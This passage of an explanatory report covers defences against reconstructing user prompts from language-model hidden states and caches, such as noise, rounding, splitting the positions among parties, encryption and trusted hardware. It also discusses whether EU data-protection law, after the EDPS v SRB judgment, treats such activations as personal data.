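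| Change to the model | Rouge-L, unshuffled states | Rouge-L, positions and entries shuffled | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 93 | 7 | 101.4 |
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | 91 | 1 | 5.8 |
| Random vector before the prompt | 93 | 19 | 102.9 |
| 8-bit rounding | 89 | 73 | 97.6 |
| 4-bit rounding | 88 | 71 | 92.2 |

With σ = 0.1, the model lost nearly all of its ability, but the attacker still recovered most of the text from unshuffled states. The differences between 100, 101.4 and 102.9 are within the benchmark's normal variation.

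Adding noise of 0.01 and shuffling reduced the score to 7 without measurably harming the model. This is probably because sorting never moves two lists of numbers farther apart and often brings them closer. The vectors (1, 5) and (5, 1), for example, differ by 4 in each entry but are identical once sorted. An attacker who has to compare sorted lists has much smaller gaps to work with, so less noise is enough to hide them. Thomas and colleagues call this combination a potential solution but caution that an improved attack might succeed against it.

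An attacker with several noisy copies of the same state can also average them to reduce the noise. If the system draws fresh noise for each copy, averaging 100 copies cuts the noise's standard deviation to a tenth.

Adding noise only in directions that later layers don't use would reduce the damage to the model. If a state is (3, 7) and later layers give the second entry zero weight, adding noise to the 7 doesn't change the model's output. But the attacker can ignore the second entry too and compare candidate prompts using only the first. The noise therefore protects the prompt only if many candidates also have 3 as their first entry, so that the part of the state the model uses doesn't identify the text.

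The trade-off is easier for sentence embeddings because a little noise can hide a text's wording while preserving its gist, as tests on vec2text showed.

### Rounding, splitting, encryption and trusted hardware

Coarse rounding is weak protection by itself. The 4-bit version of Gemma lost about 8% of its benchmark score, but the attacker's reconstructions still scored 88. That test rounded the model rather than the stored states. When von Strauss rounded the last-token states to 4 bits, fewer than one in a million pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Rounding sentence embeddings protected better against vec2text, but only in tests where the attack models had not been trained on rounded vectors.

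Another defence is to divide the positions among several parties, so that none has the whole hidden-state matrix. Thomas and colleagues use this approach in *Cascade* (2025), which they also include in the published version of their attack paper, *Hidden No More* (2025). Dividing the positions hinders the token-by-token search, which soon becomes impractical when several consecutive states are missing. They report that Cascade resists both a generalised form of their search and trained inverters, and that it is orders of magnitude faster than cryptographic schemes.

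Cascade has no cryptographic guarantee, so an undiscovered attack might still work. It also depends on the parties keeping their shares to themselves, because the pooled shares would form the complete matrix.

Full encryption gives the strongest protection because the host computes on data it can't read. But it is slower and often loses some quality, since most multi-party schemes replace functions such as softmax with polynomial approximations. For protecting the cache, Luo and colleagues consider both ordinary encryption and homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted numbers, too slow for services that must respond in real time. They also rule out differential privacy, which adds enough noise to mathematically limit what an attacker can learn, because it often makes the model unacceptably inaccurate.

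Encrypting only the connection adds little overhead, but it doesn't protect the prompt from the server that receives it. *OSNIP* (2026) considers a server that follows the protocol correctly, has the weights, and logs every embedding it receives. If those were ordinary token embeddings, the server could look each one up in its own embedding table. In *OSNIP*, the user's device disguises the embeddings with a secret key before sending them. A third party prepares the software, so the user has to trust that party instead of the server.

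Some schemes replace each token with another one before the text leaves the device. If a token always gets the same replacement, the scheme is a substitution cipher, and an attacker can analyse how often tokens occur. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (2026) therefore combines token replacement with noise and transformed weights, and analyses how well this resists the search by Thomas and colleagues.

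Trusted hardware keeps the prompt and the hidden states in protected memory while the model runs at close to normal speed. But the key-value cache often leaves that memory, and the hardware doesn't protect it outside. KV-Cloak would protect the cache there and add less than 1% to latency. A provider could instead keep the whole cache in protected memory, but it would then serve fewer users at once.

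### Whether data-protection law covers activations

Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise". They argue that any system that stores or transmits them is handling the user's exact text and should be subject to the same legal requirements as one that holds the prompt, including deletion requirements.

A 2024 paper by the Hamburg data protection commissioner argued that a language model's weights are not personal data because training turns texts into abstract mathematical representations. That argument concerned what remains of the training data in the weights. Hidden states are different because the model computes them from a user's prompt, and someone who has them and the weights can reconstruct that prompt.

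The main objection is that, in law, whether data is personal also depends on whether the holder can identify a person. The EU's highest court dealt with this question on 4 September 2025, in a case between two EU bodies, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board (SRB).

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) handled the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017 and collected comments from the bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with random codes that only the SRB could link back to people, according to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*. It then passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments. A lower court partly annulled that finding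 in 2023. Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB* gives the reason as Deloitte having no realistic or lawful means of identifying the commenters.

The Court of Justice of the European Union set aside the lower court's ruling in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), it held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions, and that the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the original collector can identify them when it collects the data. The court agreed, however, that coded data are not personal for everyone. Their status depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*. The case concerned the rules for EU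 institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers companies, defines personal data identically.

The judgment concerned comments, not activations. Deloitte could read the comments but didn't know who had written them, whereas someone who holds hidden states has to reconstruct the text before it matters whether the text identifies anybody. A prompt asking to convert miles to kilometres identifies no one, whoever holds it, unless it comes with an account name.

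Under the court's approach, whether activations are personal data depends on who holds them. The company that collected the prompt has the text, so the prompt is as personal for it as before. By the court's reasoning, the company would also have to tell users who else receives their data, even if the recipient gets only hidden states. A server operator who receives an open model's hidden states at every position can recover a 50-token prompt in minutes, so it is hard to argue that the operator lacks reasonable means. A thief who steals hidden states from a company with a secret model, and can't query that model, may have no practical way to recover the text.

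Nikolaou and colleagues are right about complete hidden-state matrices from open models, but their claim about "any system" is too broad, because their method needs the weights and a state for every position. But the law applies a less strict test than exact recovery. An inverter that gets a third of the words wrong but recovers a patient's name and diagnosis has still recovered personal data.

The holder of stored activations can also gain the ability to reconstruct the input text later. The token-by-token search dates from 2025, so activations that seemed unreadable when saved in 2023 may now be readable. A company that stores activations from another firm's private model would have to reconsider their privacy status if the firm published the weights or they leaked.
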